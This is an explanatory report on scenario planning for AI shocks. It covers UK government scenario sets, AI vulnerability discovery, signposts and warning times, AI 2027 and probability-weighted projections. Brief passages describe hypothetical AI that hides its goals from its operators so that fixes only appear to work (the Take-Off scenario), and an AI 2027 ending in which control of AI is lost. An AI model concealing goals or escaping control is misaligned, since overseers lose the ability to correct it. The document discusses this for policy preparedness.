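# Scenario planning for AI capability and deployment shocks

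## What is scenario planning, and what counts as an AI shock?

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for a future that nobody can predict with confidence. Planners write a few contrasting accounts of how the coming years might go, then check how a plan, policy or budget would fare in each. Armed forces and companies have done this for decades. Governments, central banks and research institutes now apply the method to artificial intelligence because they worry about sudden change. An AI system may turn out far more capable than people expected, or people may start using AI in new ways, in much greater numbers or with much less supervision. Some of these organisations write scenarios before anything has happened, while others wait until an event has shown them a danger. It isn't obvious which approach is better, since early planners may prepare for the wrong thing and those who wait may run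 out of time.

### One danger, four tools

An AI model could find flaws in software much faster than people can repair them, and something close to this is already happening. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report on its programme to secure widely used software, states that the AI company's partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in one month with its model Claude Mythos Preview. The slow part of the work used to be finding flaws and is now checking, reporting and patching them. By 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects, who had patched 75. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it expected many more patches to follow, but they give a fair idea of the problem.

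A forecaster would turn this danger into a claim with a date and a probability. For example, the forecaster might give a 30% chance (an invented number) that by the end of 2027 somebody will release an open-weight model that finds flaws as well as Mythos Preview did. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, the numbers set by training, so anyone with the hardware can run it and the developer cannot recall it. The forecast will turn out right or wrong, and with enough such forecasts we can score the forecaster. But the forecast is of very little use to the head of IT at a hospital.

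A scenario traces how the same danger could unfold. Suppose such a model appears in March. Within weeks, criminal groups use it to look for flaws in the software that hospitals use for patient records. The volunteers who maintain one shared component receive four hundred reports in a month, most of them genuine, and fix thirty. Suppliers release patches in bursts, and each patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Hospitals that test every update before installing it fall further behind each week. The scenario only has to be plausible, coherent and detailed enough to test a plan against, so planners can use it without believing it will happen.

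A stress test checks the plan against the scenario. For example, a hospital group might install updates once a month, after two weeks of testing. Under the scenario, a serious flaw could stay unpatched for six weeks after attackers have learned of it, so the policy fails. The group can then change the policy, perhaps by testing urgent patches in two days or taking the records system off the internet, and run the check again. A bank would test its balance sheet against the scenario to see how long an outage it could absorb.

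A tabletop exercise puts people into the scenario. The hospital group's chief executive, head of IT and lawyer sit in a room with someone from the software supplier while a facilitator reads out the events in stages. At each stage they decide what to do, knowing only what they would know by then. An exercise can reveal in ten minutes that nobody on duty at the weekend has the authority to shut down the records system, which a stress test of the patching policy would probably miss.

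### Planning without agreed probabilities

Scenarios are useful for planning around AI because people disagree about the odds of different outcomes. If they agreed, planners could weight each outcome by its probability and buy protection accordingly, as an insurer does with house fires. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, collects estimates of when AI will match people across most kinds of work. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers checked it. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus estimated about 2033 in early 2026, and some leaders of AI companies expected it within one to four years. Different definitions account for part of the gap, but Sarma and colleagues add that people with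 similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often still reach very different conclusions.

Planners call this deep uncertainty. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* uses the term when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how likely future events are or which model best links actions to consequences. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), a set of scenarios for UK policymakers, goes further and states that collecting more data cannot resolve such uncertainty. That seems a little strong for AI, where new data arrive every month. The problem is more that policymakers often have to decide before the data they need are available.

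People who disagree about how likely a scenario is can still plan for it together by asking whether their current plan would survive it. Suppose one hospital manager expects criminals to have an AI tool that finds software flaws within a year, and her colleague thinks they never will. Both can see that monthly patching would fail if criminals had the tool, and that faster patching would help against criminals without it, so they can agree to patch faster without settling their argument. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners, similarly, may argue about the odds of a particular attack but don't wait for a consensus before preparing a response.

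This has limits. Somebody still has to decide which futures are plausible enough to write down. And if a measure is expensive and helps in only one scenario (a complete duplicate of the records system, for instance), people go back to arguing about how likely that scenario is.

The method came out of Cold War defence work. According to the magazine strategy+business, Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at RAND, began telling brief stories in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons; other histories date the method's beginning to the 1950s. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, traces the technique from thermonuclear defence projects to corporate planning departments, which took it up from the late 1960s. The research institute SRI says it was among the first to formalise the technique, and its *Scenario planning* lists Shell, ARCO and DuPont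 as users of its approach. Scenarios appealed partly because of a weakness in forecasts. Pierre Wack, a founder of scenario work at Shell, observed that forecasts tend to be wrong when a firm needs them most, during big shifts that make its whole strategy obsolete. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that forecasters usually assume tomorrow's world will be much like today's, which works reasonably well until the world changes substantially.

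### Capability jumps and deployment shocks

A plan that assumes steady AI progress can fail for two reasons. One is a capability jump, meaning a rise in what AI systems can do that is clearly larger, or comes clearly earlier, than the previous trend implied.

That definition needs a trend to compare with. A common choice is the time horizon, a measure from the research organisation METR. It is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A time horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that the system works for two hours. Because the measure is based on software tasks and partial reliability, the Government Office for Science warns against assuming that it shows the same degree of autonomy on other kinds of task.

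The other is a deployment shock, a sudden change in who uses AI, what they use it for, or how much autonomy it has. It can happen with or without a jump in capability. For example, if a large software supplier starts letting its AI agents change live systems without a person's approval, its customers face a small deployment shock, even though the model is the same as the day before.

Mythos Preview was a jump in capability without much of a deployment shock. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, describes gains above the trend of the company's earlier models. The model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own. Largely because of those skills, Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave access to a limited number of partners for defensive work, which kept the number of people who could use the new capability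 small. Anthropic's own staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the system card was published. But even this restricted use produced more reports than some open-source maintainers could handle, and a few asked Anthropic to slow down.

ChatGPT is the opposite case. *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* (Roose, 2023) reports that OpenAI had spent 2022 working towards its next large model, GPT-4, when in mid-November an executive told staff to release a free chatbot within two weeks. Its working title was "Chat with GPT-3.5". According to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023), OpenAI presented it to a journalist the day before the launch as an incremental update, and was then astonished by the reception. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. By OpenAI's own description the technology had improved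 only a little, but the release let many more people use it, and made it much easier to use.

The gap between the two can also be very long. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when it is put into operational use, and when it begins to have measurable effects on society. They cite the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption. They caution against expecting such a delay from AI, since software spreads almost at once.

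The distinction between capability and deployment shocks matters because some plans depend on what a model can do and others on how widely it is used. A model that finds security flaws is dangerous as soon as one capable attacker has it, so security planners have to track capability. Plans for retraining workers can wait for evidence from the labour market, because a model displaces few workers if hardly anyone uses it. Both shocks can happen at once, for instance if a developer released a model with Mythos Preview's skills to the general public before defenders had caught up.

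### Standing and event-driven scenarios

A standing scenario set consists of several contrasting scenarios that an organisation prepares before any particular event and keeps for reuse. An event-driven scenario is one an organisation writes, or substantially rewrites, in response to a visible event.

A health ministry that wrote five scenarios for AI in hospitals in 2024, including one with a wave of AI-assisted attacks, would have a standing set. A ministry that used Anthropic's system card in April 2026 to work out how criminals could use a similar model against hospitals would have an event-driven scenario. The second ministry would have a much better idea of the attack but much less time to rehearse than the first, which might have prepared for the wrong kind of attack.

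Many real exercises mix the two. The UK set is a standing one, first developed in 2023 and updated for June 2026 because AI had changed so much. Similarly, the International AI Safety Report, which is an annual review of the science rather than a set of scenarios, needed two extra updates in autumn 2025. Sarma and colleagues recount that capabilities were advancing too fast for a yearly cycle. So asking how much of an exercise existed before the event is often more informative than asking which type it is.

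### Warning time and response time

An organisation with scenarios of either kind still has to notice when the world begins to resemble one of them. Flood planners have developed two useful terms for this. A signpost is an observable development that shows which scenario the world is moving towards. A trigger is a value of that signpost at which the organisation has agreed in advance to take a specific action. For example, the hospital group might track the number of serious unpatched flaws in its suppliers' software and agree to switch to emergency patching if the number reaches fifty.

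Good signposts are hard to choose. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) explain how to choose them for the Dutch flood-protection programme. They argue that sea level tends to give an early and fairly clean signal because it lies close to the source of the change. Flood damage shows up later and depends on many other things, but it is better at convincing the people who have to act. For the hospital group, new AI models' scores on tests of hacking skill would correspond to sea level, and the number of hospitals breached by attackers would correspond to flood damage.

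Signposts also involve a trade-off between precision and speed. *How to evaluate a monitoring system for adaptive policies* (Raso, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2019) considers a signpost for floods on the Niger River that uses thirty years of peak flows. A long record makes the signpost more precise but slower to reflect changes in the river.

Warning time is the time between a usable signal and the event it signals. Response time is the time an organisation needs to notice the signal, decide, and put a measure in place. Haasnoot and colleagues require a timely signpost to leave enough time to prepare and implement the next measure, and Raso and colleagues put the same idea as a rule: detecting a change and adapting to it should not be slower than the change itself. This gives a simple test:

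*A signal is useful only if warning time > response time, where response time = time to notice + time to decide + time to implement.*

As an invented example, suppose criminals obtain a capable flaw-finding model 120 days after the first high test score. The hospital group needs 15 days to notice the score, 40 to agree on what to do and 80 to speed up its patching. That makes 135 days, which is 15 too many. If the board has agreed on a trigger beforehand, the 40 days of deciding might shrink to 5. The group would then need 100 days and finish 20 days before criminals obtain the model.

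The test applies to a signal and a measure together. A warning that comes too late to set up a new patching routine may still leave enough time to disconnect the records system from the internet, if that takes two days.

A poorly chosen signpost can lag so much that it uses up the warning time. By convention, people who find a software flaw publish it 90 days after discovery, or around 45 days after a patch becomes available if that comes sooner. Anthropic points out that published flaws therefore lag behind what AI models can already do. If the hospital group counted published flaws, it could lose up to three months of warning.

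A signal that passes the test can still be a poor one, because early signals are often doubtful. Haasnoot and colleagues also ask for reliability, meaning few false alarms and few missed ones. A weak signal can still justify a modest response. When early signs suggested that the sea might rise faster than the Dutch scenarios assumed, the programme commissioned more research but did not change its construction schedule.

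## How is a standing set of AI scenarios built and revised?

Building a standing set of scenarios is mostly a matter of narrowing down possible futures. Even a handful of uncertain factors can combine in dozens of ways, and no civil servant will test a policy against dozens of scenarios, so the builders need a defensible way to choose four or five. The Government Office for Science has built two sets of AI scenarios for 2030 and explained its method in both editions, so readers can see how it chose the scenarios and what it did when AI progress outpaced them.

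The Government Office for Science built the first edition, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), in 2023 and, by its own later account, published it in April 2025. Its cover is dated January 2024. The 2026 edition gives the date as January 2024, April 2024 and April 2025 in different places, and *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026), a Global Government Forum news article about the new edition, gives it as 2023. The delay matters more than the inconsistent dates, because each scenario included imagined turning points in 2025, and that year had already begun by the time the public could read them.

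### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The office worked quickly in 2023 because it wanted the scenarios to inform the AI Safety Summit that the UK hosted that November. It consulted more than 70 experts from industry, universities and government. It combined ordinary workshops with general morphological analysis, in which planners list the factors that matter and the values each could take, then remove the combinations that are inconsistent.

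The experts began with 27 smaller uncertainties, such as how much computing power would be available or how the public would feel about AI. The office grouped these into five critical uncertainties, which are factors that are important to the outcome and hard to predict. Developments that seemed important but fairly predictable became background assumptions in every scenario. For example, in all five scenarios the most advanced models keep improving and a few large companies stay at or near the front.

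For each critical uncertainty, the office then wrote down two outcomes for 2030 that were extreme but still plausible:

| Critical uncertainty | One extreme | The other extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Gradual gains in systems that answer requests under human oversight | Early artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most mental tasks), able to set its own goals and improve itself |
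| Access | Large technology firms own and control most systems | Start-ups and open-source developers run many systems themselves |
| Safety | Safety measures keep pace with AI | Safety measures lag, and some critical systems rely on AI anyway |
| Use | AI is part of many daily routines | People and businesses use AI less and view it more negatively |
| Global cooperation | Countries align their rules and share resources | Rules diverge, conflict grows and supply chains suffer |

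The office conceded that using only two extremes per factor was unrealistic, but it needed to simplify to keep the number of combinations manageable. Five factors with two values each already give 2⁵ = 32.

To eliminate scenarios, the office tested each extreme against every other, looking for pairs that were particularly implausible or incoherent. The ten extremes form 40 pairs across different factors. Each pair appears in eight of the 32 full combinations, because the other three factors can each take either extreme (2³ = 8), so rejecting one pair removes eight combinations. With a grid this small, the experts could have judged every full combination almost as easily. Testing pairs saves far more work on a larger grid. For example, six factors with five values each give 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

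Consider the pair "less safe" and "higher use". The experts thought that people and businesses would be unlikely to trust systems with safety problems, and that heavy use went best with safe systems. Now take a world in which AI is highly capable, a few firms control it, it is unsafe, everybody uses it, and countries hardly cooperate. This world contains the suspect pair. If the experts reject the pair, the world goes, together with the seven others that contain it. (This example is a reconstruction from the experts' published views about which outcomes fit together. It is not a record of what the office struck out.)

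The experts' views can't have automatically ruled scenarios out. They also thought that high capability fitted best with controlled access, because the leading systems would need enormous amounts of data and computing power. Yet in one of the final five scenarios, open-source developers produce the most capable systems of all. The office made this coherent by supposing that a chip shortage pushes open-source developers towards designs that need less computing power, and that one of these designs turns out to be a breakthrough. So a pair that looks implausible in a grid can become plausible once somebody works out how it might come about. This is a weakness of the method as well as a strength, because which pairs are kept depends partly on how inventive the participants are.

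Thirteen combinations were left after the elimination, and experts voted to choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". That is a sensible criterion for a stress test, because similar scenarios would mostly repeat the same test. But the criterion doesn't take likelihood into account, so the eight coherent combinations that lost the vote may be just as probable as the five that won. A department whose plan survives all five scenarios still knows rather little about how the plan would fare in the other eight.

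The office then replaced the two extremes for each factor with a scale of 1 to 5 and wrote a full narrative for each scenario. In *AI Disappoints*, progress is slow and investors look elsewhere. *AI "Wild West"* has many moderately capable systems from many countries, including tools made for criminals. In *AI Disrupts the Workforce*, narrow and technically safe systems take over people's jobs. In *Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*, a system is so general that nobody can evaluate it across all its uses.

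The fifth scenario, *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, centers on a surprise from open-source developers. In the late 2020s, they combine several narrow systems into highly capable agents and release them. The large companies need a few weeks to catch up. By then, a small number of fast-moving users have caused accidents and launched attacks, and some have made scientific breakthroughs.

The first edition also contained "wildcards", radical events that the office considered possible but unlikely by 2030. In one, a security breach at the leading AI company makes its best models available to anyone with the computers to run them. The office suggested that policymakers use the wildcards as shocks to test their plans.

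### What changed in 2026

For the new edition, the Government Office for Science worked with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, held workshops with civil servants from across government, and sent drafts to outside reviewers. It kept the critical uncertainties broadly the same but rewrote all the evidence behind them.

The main structural change was to split labour displacement from adoption and make it a sixth critical uncertainty. Reviewers had pointed out that how widely people use AI and how it affects employment are separate questions. The office also renamed "safety" as "security" and moved constraints such as chip shortages from access to capability, since they mainly affect how fast AI improves.

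Six factors with two extremes each would give 64 combinations, but the office describes no new round of elimination and voting. It mostly kept the themes of the old scenarios and rewrote the stories around new evidence. This saves effort and lets departments compare the two editions, but it risks missing a combination that was rejected in 2023 and has since become plausible.

The table gives the 2026 scores. If a scenario has a predecessor, the 2023 score follows in brackets. The 2023 scores come from the web version of the Government Office for Science's first edition.

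| 2026 scenario (closest predecessor) | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn (*AI Disappoints*) | 1 (1) | 3 (1) | 4 (4) | 1 (2) | 1 | 3 (3) |
| Open Frontier (*AI "Wild West"*) | 1 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 (2) | 3 (3) | 3 | 2 (2) |
| Augmented Growth (new) | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy (*AI Disrupts the Workforce*) | 3 (4) | 1 (1) | 4 (5) | 5 (3) | 4 | 1 (1) |
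| Take-Off (*Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge*) | 5 (5) | 2 (1) | 1 (4) | 4 (5) | 5 | 1 (2) |

In Slow Burn, AI writes nearly all code and beats experts at tasks whose results a computer can check, but it remains weak at open-ended work and original ideas. Progress slows after 2028. Many organisations tightly control their use of AI because of legal risk, unreliability and public opposition, so it spreads about as slowly as electricity did in the early twentieth century.

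In the Open Frontier scenario, AI has the same level of capability, but open-weight models have nearly caught up with the best closed ones. Businesses and criminals can both adapt them cheaply. AI can run hacking campaigns lasting weeks, and attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of capability. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including tasks that would take an experienced person a month or longer. If the trend the office cites continues, AI could complete software tasks of that length before 2030. In Augmented Growth, people remain involved in most tasks, many new jobs appear and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies supply most users, firms automate whole roles, and only half of the workers they replace find new jobs.

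In the much more extreme Take-Off scenario, AI outperforms human experts at virtually every mental task, an arms race between the United States and China takes priority over safety, and the leading system has acquired goals that its operators don't know about.

The repeated capability scores are useful because the planner has to separate what AI can do from how people use it, and so distinguish a capability jump from a deployment shock. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would have been harder to tell apart under the 2023 scheme, which counted jobs as part of use, because adoption is high in both.

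An annex to the 2026 report explains how the office revised the old scenarios. The office merged *Unpredictable Advanced AI* into Take-Off because both it and *Knife's Edge* dealt with AI systems that don't act as intended. Augmented Growth replaced *Unpredictable Advanced AI*, partly to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. The office raised adoption in Transformation Economy from 3 to 5, reasoning that AI can't displace workers on a large scale unless many firms adopt it. It lowered security in Take-Off from 4 to 1 to emphasize misaligned AI.

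The annex isn't complete or fully consistent with the scenarios. It gives Slow Burn an access score of 2, but the scenario itself gives 3. It also omits some smaller changes, such as the drop in capability from 4 to 3 between *AI Disrupts the Workforce* and Transformation Economy. These problems wouldn't matter much in a workshop, but the scores are rough judgements, so a difference of one point doesn't mean much.

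Comparing scores between the editions is riskier still, because the scale has changed. In 2023, the lowest plausible capability for 2030 was a system limited to "call and response" under human oversight. By 2026, the office was describing agents that plan and carry out longer tasks with minimal human intervention, so the bottom of a scale meant to last until 2030 was obsolete in less than three years. A score of 1 now stands for systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. The AI in "Open Frontier" is therefore far stronger than the AI in "Wild West", even though the score fell from 3 to 1.

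Take-Off describes highly capable but unsafe AI that a few organisations control, nearly everyone uses, and countries compete over. Rejecting the combination of "less safe" and "higher use", as in the example above, would have removed this scenario. The office makes the pair coherent by having the AI system hide its goals. Incidents look isolated, fixes appear to work, and competitive pressure gives everyone a reason to believe that the system is safe. The experts in 2023 reasoned about whether people would trust a system, but people can trust a system that isn't safe. Planners should probably record why they removed each combination, so that the next team can check whether the reason still holds.

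### Why the set has no odds and no UK policy

The Government Office for Science puts the likelihood of each scenario outside the scope of its report, mainly because of the deep uncertainty described in the previous section. The scenarios also overlap, which makes it hard to assign them probabilities. Probabilities are easiest to interpret when exactly one of the listed outcomes will occur, as with the faces of a die. The office expects the future to contain elements of all five scenarios, and perhaps to move from one to another, so it is unclear what a 20% chance of Open Frontier would mean.

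Leaving out probabilities also makes it harder for officials to prepare only for the scenario they consider most likely. But a department that can fund only one measure gets no help choosing between one that works in Slow Burn and one that works in Take-Off. Some other scenario writers attach dates and probabilities.

The office still makes some judgements of likelihood. In its key findings, it expects the market for the most advanced AI to remain highly concentrated towards 2030, whereas in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at the frontier. This suggests that the office thinks Open Frontier is less likely than some of the other scenarios, although it never puts this in numbers.

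The scenarios also assume that the UK government does nothing new about AI, so that officials can add their own proposal to each scenario and ask what difference it would make. Suppose a department wants to test a retraining scheme for displaced office workers. If Transformation Economy already included a successful retraining scheme, the department would learn nothing from the test.

This choice makes the scenarios gloomier. In 2023 the office left out any largely favourable future because most of the experts it consulted thought that reaching one would take government action. It also admitted that it was implausible for the UK government to do nothing until 2030. The Augmented Growth scenario partly corrects the gloom but is hard to reconcile with the rule. In it, the EU and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the UK, have agreed on shared safety standards for the most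 capable systems. It is hard to see how this could happen without any British policy. The rule seems to work better for domestic measures than for diplomacy.

### Adapting the scenarios and adding shocks

The set is deliberately broad because the office wants every department to start from the same futures. Each department then has to work out what those futures would mean for its own area. For example, the hospital group from the previous section could test its monthly patching policy against each scenario. In Slow Burn, attacks are common but AI helps defenders find and fix flaws, so monthly patching might be barely enough. In Open Frontier, it very probably fails. In Augmented Growth, defensive AI stops most large attacks, provided the hospitals have bought it. In Take-Off, faster patching may not help, because the danger could come from an AI system that the hospitals installed themselves.

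In the office's own example, the Department of Health and Social Care kept the structure of the scenarios but treated advanced AI as a given. Its officials reasoned that the question for health and care was how the UK would deploy and govern such systems, and whether it would capture value from them. They then reinterpreted the other uncertainties. Access, for instance, came to cover whether the health system had the infrastructure to use AI at scale and whom it would come to depend on. Global cooperation came to cover, in part, whether the UK builds its AI or buys it.

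The department selected Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and extended each further into the future to make the test harder. It examined how each would affect the health system, social care, patients, staff and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI sector to check that the scenarios were credible and to identify risks that officials might have missed.

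This seems a good way to make a general set useful, but by treating high capability as given, the department dropped Slow Burn and Open Frontier. Ordinary criminals do more damage with AI in Open Frontier than in any other scenario, and hospitals are an obvious target. The selection makes sense for a study of how to deploy AI in healthcare, but would be a poor choice for a study of hospital security. The case study describes the process but doesn't name any policy that the department changed as a result.

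Scenarios have a further blind spot that the office tries to cover with shocks. Whatever the builders treat as fairly certain ends up in the background of every scenario, so testing a plan against all five can't reveal what happens if that assumption is wrong. The office therefore asks departments to consider three types of shock:

- A policy that people expect to work fails. For example, officials might rely on safety checks agreed with AI companies, only to find that nobody can evaluate a very general system across all its uses.
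- A trend that people expect to continue stops. Most people expect the large technology companies to catch up quickly if a rival gets ahead, but perhaps they won't.
- Something happens that people did not expect at all. The office's example is a welcome one, in which the whole world agrees on safety standards for the industry.

In 2023 the office listed the continued dominance of large technology companies among the more certain developments, and added that these companies would quickly catch up with any open-source breakthrough. The shock exercise lets a department test that assumption instead of taking it for granted.

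For each shock, officials ask whether it would make some scenarios more likely, how it would change conditions in their sector, and what they could prepare to soften the effect. A capability jump fits the second type if a department has assumed that AI will keep improving at its recent rate. A deployment shock could belong to any of the three types. In the earlier example, a supplier lets its AI agents change live systems without approval. That might be an unexpected event or the failure of a rule meant to prevent it.

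### Sudden change before 2030

These scenarios are much more useful for checking whether a policy would suit the world of 2030 than for deciding how to respond to an event next spring. The narratives mainly describe an end state, and their first dated events are in 2028, so a department that starts using them in late 2026 will find none for the next twelve months. In 2028, progress begins to slow in two scenarios and the market for AI companies falls. The large jumps in capability and sudden shifts in employment start in 2029.

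The revision was a step backwards in this respect. The 2023 edition included wildcards and turning points on the way to 2030. The 2026 edition drops both and adds an outlook to 2040 for each scenario. The outlooks still cover some sudden change, but only after 2030. The one for Slow Burn warns that a period of slow progress could leave institutions unprepared for a later breakthrough, and the one for Transformation Economy raises the possibility that sudden breakthroughs are imminent.

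Merging *Unpredictable Advanced AI* into Take-Off also left the set without a scenario in which the most advanced AI suddenly becomes available to everyone. Both scenarios covered AI that doesn't behave as intended, but the older one also covered a powerful model that anyone could download, and how much could go wrong in the few weeks before governments and large companies reacted. In Take-Off, the main developers have stopped releasing open-weight models. The only 2026 scenario with an access score of 5 is Open Frontier, where general capability has the lowest score.

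It also lacks the opposite combination, in which AI is extremely capable but hardly anyone uses it. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. The office acknowledges that it generally assumes higher capability will lead to higher adoption, and that heavily restricted access or legal and cultural barriers could prevent this. Restricted access did so on a small scale in April 2026, two months before the office published its report, when Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

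The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a standing set of four trajectories to 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. These are easier to remember than the UK set's five scenarios with six scores each, and unlike the UK set they include a stall. But the OECD set is organised around the pace of progress, so planners have to work out separately who will use the technology and how. This makes it better suited to capability jumps than to deployment shocks. A trajectory to 2030 can also be quite vague about what happens in 2027.

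Adding more scenarios wouldn't solve the timing problem, because each would still describe only an end state. It would probably help more to say how a planner could tell which scenario was approaching. The office asks departments what they would need to measure to do this, and suggests that the scenarios can provide early warnings. But it doesn't set out what the government would need to be able to do in each scenario. It also offers no signposts or triggers of its own, so thirteen departments could easily end up with different lists of signals, or with none.

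Until a later edition fills this gap, a department can improvise by moving a feature of one scenario to an earlier date. The hospital group might take the criminals of Open Frontier, who can run automated hacking campaigns for weeks, and suppose that they get their tools in March 2027, thirty days after the first warning (both figures are invented). The group passes the test easily when the scenario is set in 2030, because it has more than three years to speed up its patching, but it fails with only thirty days' warning, because it needs 100 days even with a trigger agreed in advance.

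## Should an AI scenario carry dates and probabilities?

The hospital group had to make up a date for its March 2027 test because the UK scenarios contain no dated events before 2028. Because the Government Office for Science gives no odds, the group would also have to make those up to compare the value of two expensive defences. Some other writers follow a single path month by month, and others describe a few speeds of AI progress and say how likely each is. Dates and odds make a scenario easier to check and to act on, but they can lead readers to believe it more than they should.

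### One path, month by month

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is a well-known scenario with dates. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, and four co-authors published it in April 2025 as their best guess about how AI would come to outperform people at everything. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which trains AI systems to be good at AI research and uses each one to help build the next. By early 2026 in the story, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 50% faster than it could without AI. In January 2027, a newer system triples the pace. Over the rest of that year, AI overtakes every human at every task.

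AI 2027 was written one period at a time, from the period up to mid-2025 through to an ending. That draft was then scrapped and the process repeated. The scenario draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. For 2025 and 2026, it mostly extends existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that, AI in the story speeds up its own development, so the old trends are a much weaker guide. AI 2027 says events in 2027 could plausibly run up to five times faster or slower than it describes.

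The story splits after OpenBrain begins to suspect that its best system has goals nobody intended, while a Chinese rival is only months behind. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps going, loses control of its AI, and nearly everyone dies. In the "slowdown" ending, it reins the system in and builds others that are easier to monitor. The authors finished the race ending first and added the other to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same starting point, so having two endings doesn't imply that they are equally likely.

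Readers can easily misunderstand the year in the title, too. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year and the median can be far apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12% and 2030 10%, and spreads the rest over later years (all invented figures). Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will arrive later. The median is 2030, the year the running total passes 50%.

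### How the dated path has fared

Dates let scenario writers check their predictions against events. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared *AI 2027*'s measurable predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each prediction, they estimated the actual pace of progress as a percentage of the predicted pace. They concluded that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

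That figure depends a lot on how they averaged. They averaged first within categories such as revenue and computing power, and then across the categories, which gave 58% to 66%. Counting all 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the predictions concern computing power, which they consider less central to tracking AI progress.

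The individual results vary even more. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the $18 billion in the story, but its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. AI sped up AI research less than the authors had predicted, which they now attribute mainly to overestimating the effect at the start. The time horizon for coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph they had published, which contained an error.

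Most of the predictions in AI 2027 that its authors couldn't put a number on held up, but at least one exception matters to planners. In the story, OpenBrain is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The authors now think the real gap between the leading American companies is zero to two months. A government that planned for one clear leader would have to deal with several companies at once.

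The authors then used the 65% to update their dates. In the story, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. That year begins 21 months after the story's publication in April 2025 and ends after 33 months. At 65% of the pace, those intervals become 32 and 51 months, which moves the phase to between late 2027 and mid-2029. The authors also expect computing power and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly, so they estimate mid-2028 to mid-2030.

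This is an advantage over a scenario that only describes an end state. Nobody can yet say whether events are moving at 65% of the pace in the UK's Slow Burn scenario. But the authors graded their own work, and the 2025 predictions they graded were the easier ones because they came largely from extending trends. The claims about 2027 are much more important and much harder to check in advance. The authors expect that even at the end of 2026 it will be hard to be highly confident about whether this phase will begin in 2027.

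According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed back their dates for artificial general intelligence during 2025, then brought them forward in early 2026 after rapid progress at Anthropic. A planner who had tied a budget to their most recent date would have had to revise it twice in about a year.

### Three speeds with a percentage each

The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026) takes a different approach. The German institute describes three speeds of progress over 36 months and tells European decision-makers how likely it thinks each one is:

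| Projection | What happens to AI capability by 2029 | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | It improves only marginally, and change comes from wider use of existing systems | 5% |
| Continued Pace | It improves about as fast as in recent years | 50% |
| Accelerated Pace | Gains compound, perhaps with sudden jumps, as AI contributes to AI research | 45% |

The institute calls these three futures "projections" because it doesn't consider them full scenarios. They differ only in how fast capability improves, so the institute can define them so that exactly one fits best, and then attach odds to each. The UK scenarios overlap too much for that. But the institute's odds don't cover deployment shocks, such as a hospital group's supplier giving its AI agents more freedom, because the institute treats adoption and policy as consequences of capability.

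The institute bases its odds on four drivers: new ways of building and training AI, the ability of AI agents to work unsupervised, the automation of AI research, and robotics. It follows several signals for each. For agents, these include test scores on real software problems, the number of companies that have moved agents from pilot projects into production, and how well several agents work together. It then combines the drivers using what it calls structured judgement, without a formula, and weights them roughly equally. It considers the automation of AI research the driver most likely to move the world from Continued to Accelerated Pace.

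The appliedAI Institute gives its Plateau scenario only a 5% probability because progress would have to stall on all four drivers at once, probably after an outside shock such as a war or a major accident. Its 45% for Accelerated Pace rests partly on reports that AI writes about 90% of the code at Anthropic and partly on public predictions by AI company leaders. These leaders' views are relevant, but they have a commercial interest in people expecting rapid progress. Someone who gave their predictions less weight could easily arrive at 30%, and the published reasoning doesn't show why 45% is better.

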